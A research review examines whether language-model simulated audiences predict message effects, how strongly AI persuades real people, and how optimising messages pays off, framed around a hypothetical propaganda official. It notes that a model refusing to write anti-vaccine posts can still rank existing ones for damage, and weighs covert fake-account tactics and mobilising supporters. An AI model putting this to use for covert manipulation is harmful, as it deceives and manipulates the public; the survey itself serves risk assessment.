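The strongest evidence for simulated audiences is *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, which a team led by the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar published in *Nature* in July 2026. The team collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. They gave GPT-4 profiles of imaginary participants and the text that each experimental group had seen, and asked it to predict how the participants would answer. They then calculated the effects from these predictions as an experimenter would from real people's answers.

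The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human participants. An earlier version of the work, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 across 476 effects, which means the predictions accounted for about 72 per cent of the variation in the real effects. GPT-4 could not simply have remembered the results, because the correlation stayed high for experiments that were not yet public when its training data ended.

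The predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, according to Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who wrote a commentary on the study. *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, a report in the German newspaper taz, says human forecasters exaggerate effects too. The official could still pick the right message, but he would overestimate its effect.

A high correlation across many experiments is weaker evidence than it seems that a model can rank messages on a single topic. Suppose messages about an obscure tax rule move people by about ten points and messages about abortion move them by about one. A model that captures only this difference will produce a high correlation across the two topics, even if it orders the abortion messages at random. The official has already chosen his topic, a treaty, and wants to know which of a thousand messages about it will do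 best. The differences among those messages may be tiny.

The 15 megastudies in the *Nature* paper are closer to his problem. A megastudy is a large experiment that tests many treatments against the same outcome. Across the 606 effects in these studies, GPT-4's correlations were lower but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters, so both were mediocre guides. A propaganda office that would otherwise rely on its own staff might lose little by asking a model. Bickley notes that combining human and model forecasts worked better than either alone.

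Ashokkumar's team also tested whether GPT-4 could pick out the social media posts most likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley concludes that a model that refuses to write anti-vaccine messages might still help someone choose the most damaging ones from an existing set. A company that blocks only the writing of propaganda would not prevent this use.

Predicting who will respond to which message seems to be harder than predicting an average response. *The AI interviewer* reports that Cui and others repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and reproduced 76 per cent of the main effects but only 47 per cent of the interactions. A main effect is the average difference that a treatment makes. An interaction is when that difference depends on something else. For example, a message about jobs might work on miners but backfire on nurses. Personalised propaganda depends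 on such interactions.

Researchers who simulate whole social networks rarely check whether simulated treatment effects match real ones. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* that earlier work mostly checked the simulated environment. Larooij and Törnberg, for instance, reproduced known social patterns. A simulated network can form realistic clusters of like-minded users and still respond unrealistically to a campaign.

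Li and colleagues compared an effect with a human field study. They gave 13,835 simulated users feeds of real Twitter posts and added news to some feeds. Engagement with news went up, as attention to news had in the human study. But the human study measured how much news people watched, while the simulation counted likes, comments, reposts and follows. The largest simulated effect had no human counterpart. When Li and colleagues put two news posts near the top of each 40-post feed, news rose from 1.1 to 40.8 per cent of everything the users engaged with, an increase that few real platforms would see from such a small change.

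Kutzner and colleagues argue that the field tests the wrong thing, because it compares what simulated people say with what real people say, while customers want to know what people will do. They knew of no work that had tested simulated people against behaviour outside laboratory tasks and economic games. Researchers could do so using records of what people clicked on.

### Ten personas against one generic reader

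Upworthy, an American website, used to show different headlines for the same story to randomly chosen visitors and record how many clicked. Its archive of these experiments covers January 2013 to April 2015. The archive is well suited to testing whether simulated people rank messages as real people do, because each experiment has several versions of one message and shows which version real visitors clicked most often.

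*Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (Maiorano, 2026) used it to test whether personas help a model predict the winning headline. The ten fixed personas included a student who mostly watches videos, a working mother who checks Facebook in the evening and a 68-year-old retiree who avoids headlines that seem like tricks. For each headline, the model played each persona three times, each time rating from 0 to 1 how likely that person was to click. In the comparison condition, the model played "a typical U.S. social-media news reader in 2014" thirty times. Both methods produced thirty scores per headline, and the headline with the highest average was the predicted winner.

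Maiorano kept only experiments in which one headline had clearly beaten all the others. There were 190 of these, and 188 had complete scores. GPT-4.1 picked the real winner in 42.0 per cent of them with the ten personas and in 61.7 per cent with the generic reader. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the figures were 39.1 and 54.8 per cent.

How good these figures are depends on how often a random guess would win. If an experiment has *k* headlines, a guess is right with probability 1/*k*, so the chance level for a set of *N* experiments is

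*chance = (1/N) × Σ 1/kᵢ*

If half the experiments had two headlines and half had four, chance would be (0.50 + 0.25) / 2, or 37.5 per cent. Maiorano gives a chance level of 30.4 per cent for a wider set of 399 experiments that includes these 188, equivalent to about 3.3 headlines per experiment. The level for the 188 is probably a little higher, because a clear winner is less likely when there are more headlines. Measured against 30.4 per cent, GPT-4.1 was about 12 points better than chance with the personas and about 31 points better with the generic reader.

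The rest of the ranking was less accurate than the choice of winner suggests. Maiorano measured the ranking with Kendall's tau, which for GPT-4.1 is the share of headline pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The personas scored 0.088, which means they put about 54 per cent of pairs in the right order. The generic reader scored 0.345, or about 67 per cent. Random ordering would average 50 per cent.

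On average, the headlines the personas chose had click rates 46.7 per cent of the way from the worst headline's rate to the best one's. The generic reader's choices were 65.4 per cent of the way. If click rates were evenly spaced, random choices would average about half-way, so by this measure the personas may have been no help.

The study has several weaknesses. Upworthy's random assignment was faulty from June 2013 to January 2014, and some of the experiments fall in that period. With those experiments excluded, the generic reader's lead in picking winners was still 11.4 points for Gemini and 22.4 for GPT-4.1, but Gemini's advantage in ordering the headlines was no longer statistically clear. The prompts described someone browsing social media, while the clicks came from visitors to Upworthy's own site, who also saw pictures. Maiorano tried only one panel and did not test other wordings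 of the prompt. Some of these headlines may also have been in the models' training data. Maiorano discloses a commercial interest in tools that simulate readers.

Maiorano doesn't explain why the personas did worse. A plain prompt may let the model use what it has learned about popular headlines, and playing a retiree may interfere with that, but the study didn't test this.

Personas did better on Reddit. A supplementary test used titles that people had given the same image when they reposted it. The panel picked the most popular title 40.3 per cent of the time, and the generic reader 30.2 per cent. This is weaker evidence than the Upworthy result. The titles were not randomly assigned, so a post may have done well because of when it went up, and Maiorano could not document how the 600 groups of titles were chosen from a larger set. Both methods were also almost useless at ranking the titles.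 *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* also reports modest success at predicting human reactions on social media.

Upworthy's readers chose which story to open, and opening a story doesn't mean agreeing with it. The result still casts doubt on the popular assumption that a more detailed simulated audience must predict better than a simple question.

### How simulated people change their minds

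The most prominent experiments do not test persuasion. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their belief in a claim from 0 to 100 after every message in a conversation with GPT-5. About half barely changed their ratings, while the rest changed theirs a lot early on and then gradually went partway back.

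Moore and colleagues then put simulated people in the same position and had GPT-5 argue with them. For comparison, a program just repeated that the claim was true, or that it was false. Repetition moved the simulated people's beliefs about 8 points more than GPT-5's arguments did. In one example, GPT-5's arguments moved a simulated person's belief that governments should have the right to censor the internet from 2.7 to 3.0, while repetition moved it from 2.7 to 92.

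The kind of simulated person also affects how persuaders rank. In a comparison of five language models and the program that repeats itself, the program came second with ordinary simulated people, first with simulated people whose prompts included a map of related beliefs, and last with simulated people whose beliefs changed according to fixed rules. Moore and colleagues did not have real people rank the same six persuaders, so nobody knows the true order, but it would be very surprising if bare repetition beat nearly every leading model. An official who trained a writing system on ordinary simulated people could end up with one that just repeats slogans.

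In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used arguments from an online forum where the person who starts a discussion confirms whether a reply changed their view. They found that models agreed only slightly with these verdicts. The models scored between 0.079 and 0.178 on Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. If chance alone would produce agreement half the time, those scores would mean agreement in 54 to 59 per cent of cases.

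Simulated people may also behave more alike as they interact. *Simulating Public Administration Crisis* (2023) lists this as a possible limitation of its own system in long simulations, but does not measure how large or common the convergence is. If it is common, it would add to the problem seen in Storhampton, where opinions shifted even without a manipulator. Paired runs like those in IO Factory would catch some of this error, but not any interaction between the convergence and the campaign.

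### Attempts at repair

The most successful fix so far is to train the model on people's actual behavior instead of just asking it what they would do. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, also used Upworthy's archive. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on experiments from before October 2014 and tested it on later ones. In each test, the model saw two headlines with clearly different click rates and had to pick the one with the higher rate. Random guessing would be right half the time.

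| Method | Right choice, out of 2,892 pairs |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked which headline it would click | 53.7% |
| Simple statistical classifier based on words and word pairs | 69.4% |
| Anthropic's Opus 5.5, asked once | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on real clicks | 86.5% |

The comparison between the two Qwen results somewhat exaggerates the benefit of training, because the untrained version was a raw model that had not been taught to follow instructions. Opus 5.5 is a better benchmark for what an operator could get by prompting alone, and the trained Qwen still beat it by 14 points. Jung and An also tried a mixture of personas weighted to fit past clicks. It got 71.0 per cent right on a subset of 600 pairs, about the same as Opus.

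Asking the untrained Qwen model worked poorly partly because it favoured headlines phrased as questions, which in fact got fewer clicks. Jung and An cite related work in which simulated customers voiced only half as much resistance as real people who had decided not to buy. A simulated audience that is too receptive is a poor guide to which message will persuade reluctant people.

Training on behaviour has limits too. Jung and An's test headlines came from the same website as the training headlines and were shown to mostly the same kind of reader, so the result is weak evidence of how well training would work in a new country or on a new topic. On other data, training improved predictions of likes for short videos by 20 points, but for news clicks it only equalled a model given the reader's history in its prompt. No text-only method predicted how long people would watch a video much better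 than chance. Training also requires records of thousands of past experiments on the right audience, which a social network or large advertiser has but a propagandist starting from nothing lacks.

In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. In studies left out of the training data, the best model's predictions matched the real distributions of answers 36 per cent more closely. This could help a propaganda operator who has no records of his own, since the 210 experiments are open to anyone, but predicting distributions better does not necessarily mean ranking messages better.

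Other methods change the simulated people without training the model on individual behaviour. When a simulated audience is too uniform, researchers usually add randomness or longer backstories. Bang and colleagues found that this mostly makes the simulated people inconsistent. In tests with one of the models, they were only 33 to 59 per cent as reliable as real respondents when asked the same question twice. Bang and colleagues instead gave each persona a level of interest in politics, a set of values and some lasting disagreements with its own party. These personas were nearly as consistent as real people, and their opinions were correlated more realistically. They still differed from real samples more than two real samples differ from each other. They were also only partly better at predicting how people respond when a question frames an issue differently, which is the result closest to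 persuasion.

The simulated people who resisted repetition in Moore and colleagues' study work differently from ordinary ones. A language model splits each message into separate claims, and fixed rules then adjust a small network of related beliefs. Another language model rated their conversations about as human-like as real ones. But in a small test, they predicted real people's belief changes only slightly better than ordinary simulated people did, with an average error of 0.143 against 0.145. Someone also has to build a network of beliefs for every topic.

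*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that runs on a laptop and needs no interviews. It uses a language model to adjust a conventional statistical estimate. The system got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 76.8 per cent for a statistical model. On new questions it misplaced about 4.7 per cent of answers, while two alternatives that ran on a provider's servers misplaced 3.3 and 3.7 per cent. The system predicts what groups think, so an operator would still need another way to find out what changes their minds.

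A final approach combines model predictions with experiments on real people. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) works out when the predictions can make such an experiment more precise, and how to divide a budget between predictions and human participants. A propagandist could have a model cut a thousand messages down to fifty, then test those fifty on paid survey participants. Even a weak ranking has some value here, because the model only has to keep most of the good messages in the fifty.

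### Which audiences do simulations get wrong?

Kutzner and colleagues note that a language model with no information about the person it should play tends to answer like someone younger, better educated and more liberal than average. Giving the model demographic facts about the person partly corrects this. Models also do worse on topics and populations that appear less in their training data, including much of the world outside rich Western countries. *Simulating Public Opinion* mentions a similar pattern in a test of GPT-4 on published field experiments. The model chose the right outcome about 78 per cent of the time overall, but did worse on studies of gender and on studies set outside the West.

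Within the United States, the *Nature* study found that GPT-4's predictions were broadly accurate across demographic groups and somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. This need not conflict with the liberal lean that Kutzner and colleagues describe, because a model can give liberal answers when it has no persona and still predict a person's responses well when it is told that the person is a Republican.

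Political slant can also affect how easily a simulated person changes sides. Moore and colleagues had GPT-5 argue for and against restoring the vote to people convicted of serious crimes. The arguments for it moved a simulated opponent 92 points in favour, while the arguments against it didn't move a simulated supporter at all. This was a single pair of conversations, but simulated people of the type used, whose prompts included a map of beliefs, also showed the largest imbalance on average. A campaign against the treaty and a campaign for it might therefore get very different scores for reasons unrelated to how the public would react.

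People who rarely follow politics may be the hardest to simulate, if Bang and colleagues are right that models portray everyone as a loyal partisan. There are many such people, and a campaign on an unfamiliar subject like a defence treaty would have to persuade a lot of them. If they also live in a small country whose language has little text online, the official has a second reason to distrust his simulated audience. Almost all of the favourable evidence comes from Americans answering surveys in English.

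## How strongly can AI persuade real people?

AI can change the opinions of people who pay attention to it, and in text conversations it now does so better than expert human persuaders. The size of the change varies a lot. People readily accept a claim about something they had never thought about, but few voters switch between two famous candidates. Most of the change fades within months.

### Articles and short messages

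In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) compared propaganda written by GPT-3 with real propaganda. They took six articles from covert campaigns that originated in Iran or Russia. They gave GPT-3 a sentence or two from each, plus three propaganda articles on other subjects as a guide to style, and had it write three new articles on each topic. They then surveyed 8,221 American adults in December 2021. The original articles raised agreement with the propaganda from 24.4 to 47.4 per cent. The articles by GPT-3, a model that is now long obsolete, raised it to 43.5 per cent.

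GPT-3 closed the gap with a little human help. Two of its 18 articles failed to make the intended point, and without them agreement was 45.6 per cent. With a better-written prompt, and counting only the best of the three articles on each topic, agreement reached 52.7 per cent. That last figure somewhat overstates how persuasive GPT-3 was, because the researchers used the same survey answers to pick the best articles and to measure their persuasiveness, so some of those articles probably scored well by chance.

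The effects were large partly because the topics were obscure. One article claimed that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border. Few readers probably had a firm view on that beforehand, and asking them about it right after they read the article partly tests whether they took in what it said.

Messages on familiar issues are less persuasive. Bocconi University describes an experiment with nearly 26,000 Americans in which 24 language models wrote messages of about 200 words on subjects such as immigration and health care. A single AI message moved opinion by 5.77 percentage points on average, about as much as a message written by a person.

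Conversation seems to persuade people better than a fixed text. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that a conversation was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message for GPT-4o, and 52 per cent more for GPT-4.5. The conversations shifted opinions by roughly 10 points, compared with 7 for the messages. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one. But a three-point difference is hard to detect without a very large sample, and Hackenburg's team had almost 77,000 participants across its experiments.

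### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of AI with human persuaders. It covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in four experiments. In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. Software then randomly matched each participant with a human persuader or an AI model, without telling them which. After a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, participants rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

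The researchers recruited 132 ordinary people from an online survey panel as human opponents, as well as more skilled ones. They ran a four-round tournament with 1,154 contestants and invited roughly the top tenth back. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters voted on which policies to argue about, and each did about eight hours of paid research. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best performers among the tournament winners, debaters and canvassers could win up to £1,000.

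| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

AI moved people by about 13 points. Of those who started out against the policy, 48 per cent ended up supporting it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the various groups of human persuaders. None of the ordinary people, tournament winners or debaters had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

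The researchers then tried to help the debaters catch up. Forty-three of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could argue with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had shifted the other person, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 54 per cent more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. The AI's lead over the debaters, measured against the AI conversations in the same experiment, was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points afterwards.

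The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed (0.0 points, with a plausible range from −1.7 to +1.6). The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. Because the researchers changed length and speed together, the experiment can't show which mattered more.

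Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI is more persuasive because it fits in more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. This is a correlation, and the number of claims is probably not the whole explanation. After coaching, the debaters tied with an AI that made 12 claims per conversation, though the increase in their own claims implies that they made only four or five.

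Accurate and inaccurate claims were linked about equally strongly with persuasion. How much people felt their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false (a correlation of 0.05).

The AI's dependence on speed is a handicap in covert propaganda. An account that pretends to be a retired miner can't reply with 300 words in under a second without arousing suspicion. If it slows down, it argues about as well as a coached champion debater, but it loses its advantage over the best people. An operator who doesn't hide the AI may be able to keep that advantage. In Chen and colleagues' experiment on college tuition, a chatbot that admitted to being an AI was just as persuasive as one that claimed to be human. Being seen as partisan may do more harm than being seen as an AI. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*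 reports that ChatGPT is less persuasive when people believe it is politically biased.

Some features of the contest favoured the AI. Everything happened in text, which may not have suited canvassers used to talking to people. The human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared passages or start typing while they waited for a reply. They were also strangers to the people they tried to persuade, so the result is weak evidence about whether an AI could be more persuasive than someone's sister or doctor.

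The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants talked to either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for that charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The AI got more people to donate, and those who donated gave more. However, the experiment only tested how much people would give from a small sum they had received minutes earlier.

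### Why the averages disagree

Other studies report effects of 20 points, effects of 2 points, or no difference between AI and people. The results differ mostly because the studies make different comparisons and measure effects differently.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 19,145 people. Conversations with four of the models raised support for giving undocumented immigrants the lower college tuition rate by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 points for a campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds. The models also had a larger effect than an advertisement on the minimum wage, 13.6 points compared with 5.9, but that comparison is weaker because a technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page. The researchers instead took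 the advertisement's effect from their earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the participants.

In the second of their two experiments, chatbots argued against each person's existing view. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most persuasive, at 18.7 points, and xAI's Grok 4 the least, at 11.8, with models from OpenAI and Google in between. An operator's choice of model makes some difference, but even Grok 4 changed many people's minds.

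The 20.3 points are not comparable with the 13 points by which AI moved people in the contest with debaters, because one study counts supporters and the other averages ratings. Suppose 20 people out of 100 move from 45 to 55 on a scale where anything above 50 counts as support. The average rating rises by 2 points, but the share of supporters rises by 20 percentage points. The share of supporters matters more in a referendum, though it makes a small change near the middle of the scale look large.

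In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that chatbots were no more persuasive than campaign advertisements. The newer models are more capable, but the chatbot's side of a typical conversation also grew, from 281 words in the earlier comparison with short advertisements to 614 words in the new one. If AI persuades people largely through the volume of what it writes, some of the apparent progress may just come from longer conversations. A chatbot also has much more time to persuade someone over seven exchanges than an advertisement has in one minute.

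A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, seems at first to contradict all this. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants, and found practically no difference between AI and human persuaders. Their measure is called Hedges' g:

*g = c × (average outcome with AI − average outcome with human persuaders) ÷ standard deviation*

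The standard deviation describes how widely people's answers vary, and *c* corrects slightly for small samples. The pooled *g* was 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.05 to 0.09. If the standard deviation on a 0-to-100 scale were 30 points, a *g* of 0.02 would put AI about 0.6 points ahead.

The formula subtracts the human effect from the AI effect, so the value can be near zero even when both sources are very persuasive. In the GPT-3 propaganda experiment, one of the seven studies, the AI articles raised agreement by 19 points and the human articles raised it by 23, so the study's value is slightly negative.

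The pooled studies are also old for this field. Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching in May 2025, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single fixed message, so the AI couldn't reply to objections or add facts over many turns. The results also varied far more than chance would explain, so their average doesn't describe any particular use of AI well. When the researchers accounted for model, subject and format together, conversations had a clear advantage over single messages, but they warn that 12 results are too few for such an analysis. The meta-analysis is good evidence that early models wrote messages about as persuasive as people's, but much weaker evidence about today's models in conversation.

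The small effects come from election studies. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes an experiment from the 2024 US presidential campaign, in which over 2,300 people talked to a chatbot for about six minutes. Supporters of Kamala Harris moved almost 4 points out of 100 toward Donald Trump after talking to a pro-Trump chatbot, and Trump supporters moved about 2.3 points toward Harris in the reverse case. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements. Most voters had known about both candidates for years and had probably heard most of the arguments. An official can therefore expect more success turning people against an obscure clause in a defence treaty than persuading them to abandon their party.

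### From opinions to actions

Changing someone's answer on a survey does no harm by itself. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can also change what people do. In two experiments, which collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 people, British adults talked to AI models about real petitions on subjects ranging from nuclear disarmament to the welfare of pigs. The conversations lasted about seven minutes on average. Participants could then go to a separate website and sign the petition with their name and email address. The researchers counted only those who completed every step as having signed.

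The conversations increased signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat about a neutral topic. So about twenty of every hundred people who talked to the AI in the second experiment signed when they otherwise would not have.

The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05. Across eight persuasion strategies in the second, it was 0.18. Neither correlation is distinguishable from zero, but that is weak evidence on its own that the two effects are unrelated, because with only eight strategies a correlation must exceed about 0.7 to be unlikely to arise by chance. The figures also compare approaches rather than individuals,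 so people whose opinions changed may still have been more likely to sign than others.

A direct comparison of the eight strategies is more convincing. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the worst way to get signatures, which it increased by 16.2 points. Helping people plan exactly when and how they would act increased signatures by 21.2 points, and letting the AI combine all the strategies increased them by 23.7. Even the worst strategy worked well, so an operator may gain more from getting people into a conversation at all than from finding the best strategy.

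The effect on opinions was concentrated among people who did not already support the petition, whereas the effect on signing was concentrated among those who did. Hackenburg and colleagues compare this to the distinction between persuading opponents and mobilising supporters. The pattern comes from exploratory analyses, so it needs confirmation, but it makes sense because someone who already wants nuclear disarmament needs a reason to sign today rather than another argument for it.

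Mobilising supporters could be more dangerous than changing minds. Suppose that 8 per cent of people in the neighbouring country already hate the defence treaty, but hardly any of them act on it. If a campaign got a quarter of them to protest, 2 per cent of the population would be outside parliament. A researcher who measured only attitudes would find no change and conclude that the campaign had failed. Riots, coups and militias need enough supporters who are willing to act, but those supporters don't have to be a majority.

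This is also a weakness in the testing loop. If the official's software scores messages by how much they change simulated opinions, it will tend to favour factual arguments aimed at the undecided. He would need a different test to find messages that get angry supporters to act, and simulated audiences include too few people with extreme views.

Signing a petition is very different from rioting, however. It takes a minute, it is legal, and most people would be happy to tell their friends about it. The evidence was weaker even for a legal task that took some effort. Participants in the first experiment could click up to 100 times to raise money for the organisation behind the petition, and the AI conversations added only 2.3 clicks on average. That effect was no longer statistically significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded. No ethics board would let researchers test whether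 an AI can talk people into violence, so we can only guess whether the effect on signatures would extend to serious harm.

### How long the effects last

In the few experiments that followed up with participants, a good part of the persuasive effect remained after a month, but little was left after a year.

| Conversation with AI about | Time until the follow-up | Share of the effect that remained |
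|---|---|---|
| Tuition for undocumented immigrants and related policies (US) | Five weeks | 57% |
| British policy issues, with GPT-4o | One month | 36–42% |
| Candidates for US president | One month | About a third |
| British policy issues, in the contest with human experts | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

The third figure comes from *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the election experiments by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who use it to answer the criticism that such changes fade too quickly to matter. The last comes from a follow-up survey in September 2026, in which Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 people from their contest rate the policies again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 3.3, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable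 effect on donations after about four and a half months.

Most of the fading probably happens early. If 60 per cent of the remaining change in opinion faded every month, only 1 per cent would be left after five months and almost none after ten. A remainder of 14 per cent suggests that some people forget the conversation within weeks while a few change their minds for good. This comparison is rough because the studies used different models and issues.

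Human persuasion also fades over time, and AI persuasion does not seem to fade faster. In the tuition experiment, the teacher's video and the chatbot lost almost exactly the same share of their effects over five weeks.

How much the fading matters depends on what the operator wants. An effect that lasts a month is long enough if parliament votes on a treaty next week, or if a crowd only has to gather once. A government that wants its citizens to hate a neighbouring country for a generation would have to keep talking to them. These experiments did not test long series of conversations on the same subject, so nobody knows whether a tenth conversation would persuade people further or merely annoy them.

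### Paid participants and people scrolling a feed

Almost everyone in these experiments had signed up to take surveys for money, typically about £12 an hour in the British ones. They had set the time aside, and nothing else on the screen competed for their attention. In the election experiments, they also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). That might have made them more wary, but it also means they had agreed to listen.

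Payment does not fully explain why participants kept talking. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, they would have earned the same fee for leaving after two exchanges, but on average they stayed for seven and talked for nine minutes. People can evidently find it interesting to argue with an AI about politics once they have started. But the participants had chosen to take part in a study, and the researchers doubt that many others would hold such long and demanding conversations of their own accord.

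Someone scrolling through a social media feed may give a post only a second or two, whereas the 5.77 points for a single message came from people whom researchers had asked to read about 200 words. A shorter post that most users skip will do much less on average, however well an AI writes it. The 13 points from a long conversation are even less relevant to a campaign of posts from fake accounts, unless those accounts can draw people into private chats. In *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, Ben Tappin, who also worked on the Hackenburg experiments, argues that researchers have paid too much attention to how persuasive each message is and too little to how many people see it.

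Experiments also leave out the opposition that people would meet afterward, such as a rival chatbot defending the policy or a spouse disputing the AI's figures. In a real dispute over a treaty, both governments might have persuasive AI, and the effects could partly cancel out.

On the other hand, experiments that use a single conversation with a stranger may understate how persuasive AI could be with more time and trust. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, some of them about politics. They start those conversations themselves, so nobody has to get their attention first, and many return to the same chatbot day after day. If the company behind it, or a government with power over that company, wanted to push a political line, its audience would be much more like the people in these experiments than like people scrolling past a stranger's post.

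## How much does optimising a message add?

The gain from optimising a message depends on how much the candidate messages differ, how well the operator can predict which ones work, and how many there are. The number of candidates matters least. If the simulator used to predict their effects is weak, even 10,000 candidates improve the result only modestly.

### Picking the best of many

Suppose the official has N messages about the treaty. Their true persuasive effects average μ percentage points, with a standard deviation of σ, so a larger σ means the messages differ more. The software gives each message a score, and r is the correlation between the scores and the true effects. At r = 0 the scores are useless, and at r = 1 they rank the messages perfectly.

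The calculation assumes that scores and effects are jointly normal, which means that both follow bell curves and a straight line relates them. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which a message's score exceeds the average score. Messages with that score then have this average effect:

*average true effect at score z = μ + rσz*

The official picks the message with the highest z. If he draws N values at random from a standard bell curve, the highest will on average be E(N), which is about 2.5 for 100 draws and 3.9 for 10,000. Putting E(N) in place of z gives

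*expected true effect of the chosen message = μ + rσE(N)*

For illustration, let the average message move people by 2 points (μ = 2), with a spread of 1 point (σ = 1).

| Candidates | E(N) | Effect of the winner at r = 0.3 | Effect of the winner at r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 3.2 | 5.1 |

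With the weak simulator, going from 100 drafts to 10,000 adds about 0.4 points. Keeping the 100 drafts and raising r from 0.3 to 0.8 adds about 1.3 points. The official would need roughly 50 billion drafts to get the same improvement without raising r.

Nobody has measured r for messages about a defence treaty. Under the same assumptions, GPT-4.1's rankings of Upworthy headlines correspond to an r of about 0.14 with ten personas and 0.52 with one generic reader. Those tests included only experiments with a clear winner, so r for an ordinary batch of messages is probably lower.

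Predictive accuracy seems to depend more on data than on computing power. When Jung and An trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on real clicks, it predicted winning headlines better than every leading model they prompted. But even their larger trained model picked the best headline in only 46 per cent of complete tests, which had about four headlines each. It did much better on pairs whose click rates clearly differed.

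### Why the winning score is too high

When a simulator ranks many messages, the top one usually comes first partly because it is good and partly because its score is too high. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

Suppose each simulated score equals the true effect plus a random error. The true effects have a spread of 1 point, so at r = 0.3 the scores must have a spread of 3.3. The highest-scoring of 100 messages will score about 10.4 points on average, but its true effect will average about 2.8. The official will think he has gained 8.4 points over an average message, but he will have gained about 0.8. The real gain is r² times the apparent gain, or 9 per cent of it at r = 0.3 and 64 per cent at r = 0.8.

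Testing the winning message on a second simulated panel can show that it won by luck. It cannot show that the language model misjudges that kind of message, because the new panel will have the same error. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, studied a similar problem in organisations that use the same data to choose a policy and to predict its benefits. The usual methods produced estimated gains of around 60 per cent even when the true effect was zero. Accurate models, randomised data and splitting the sample did not reliably prevent this.

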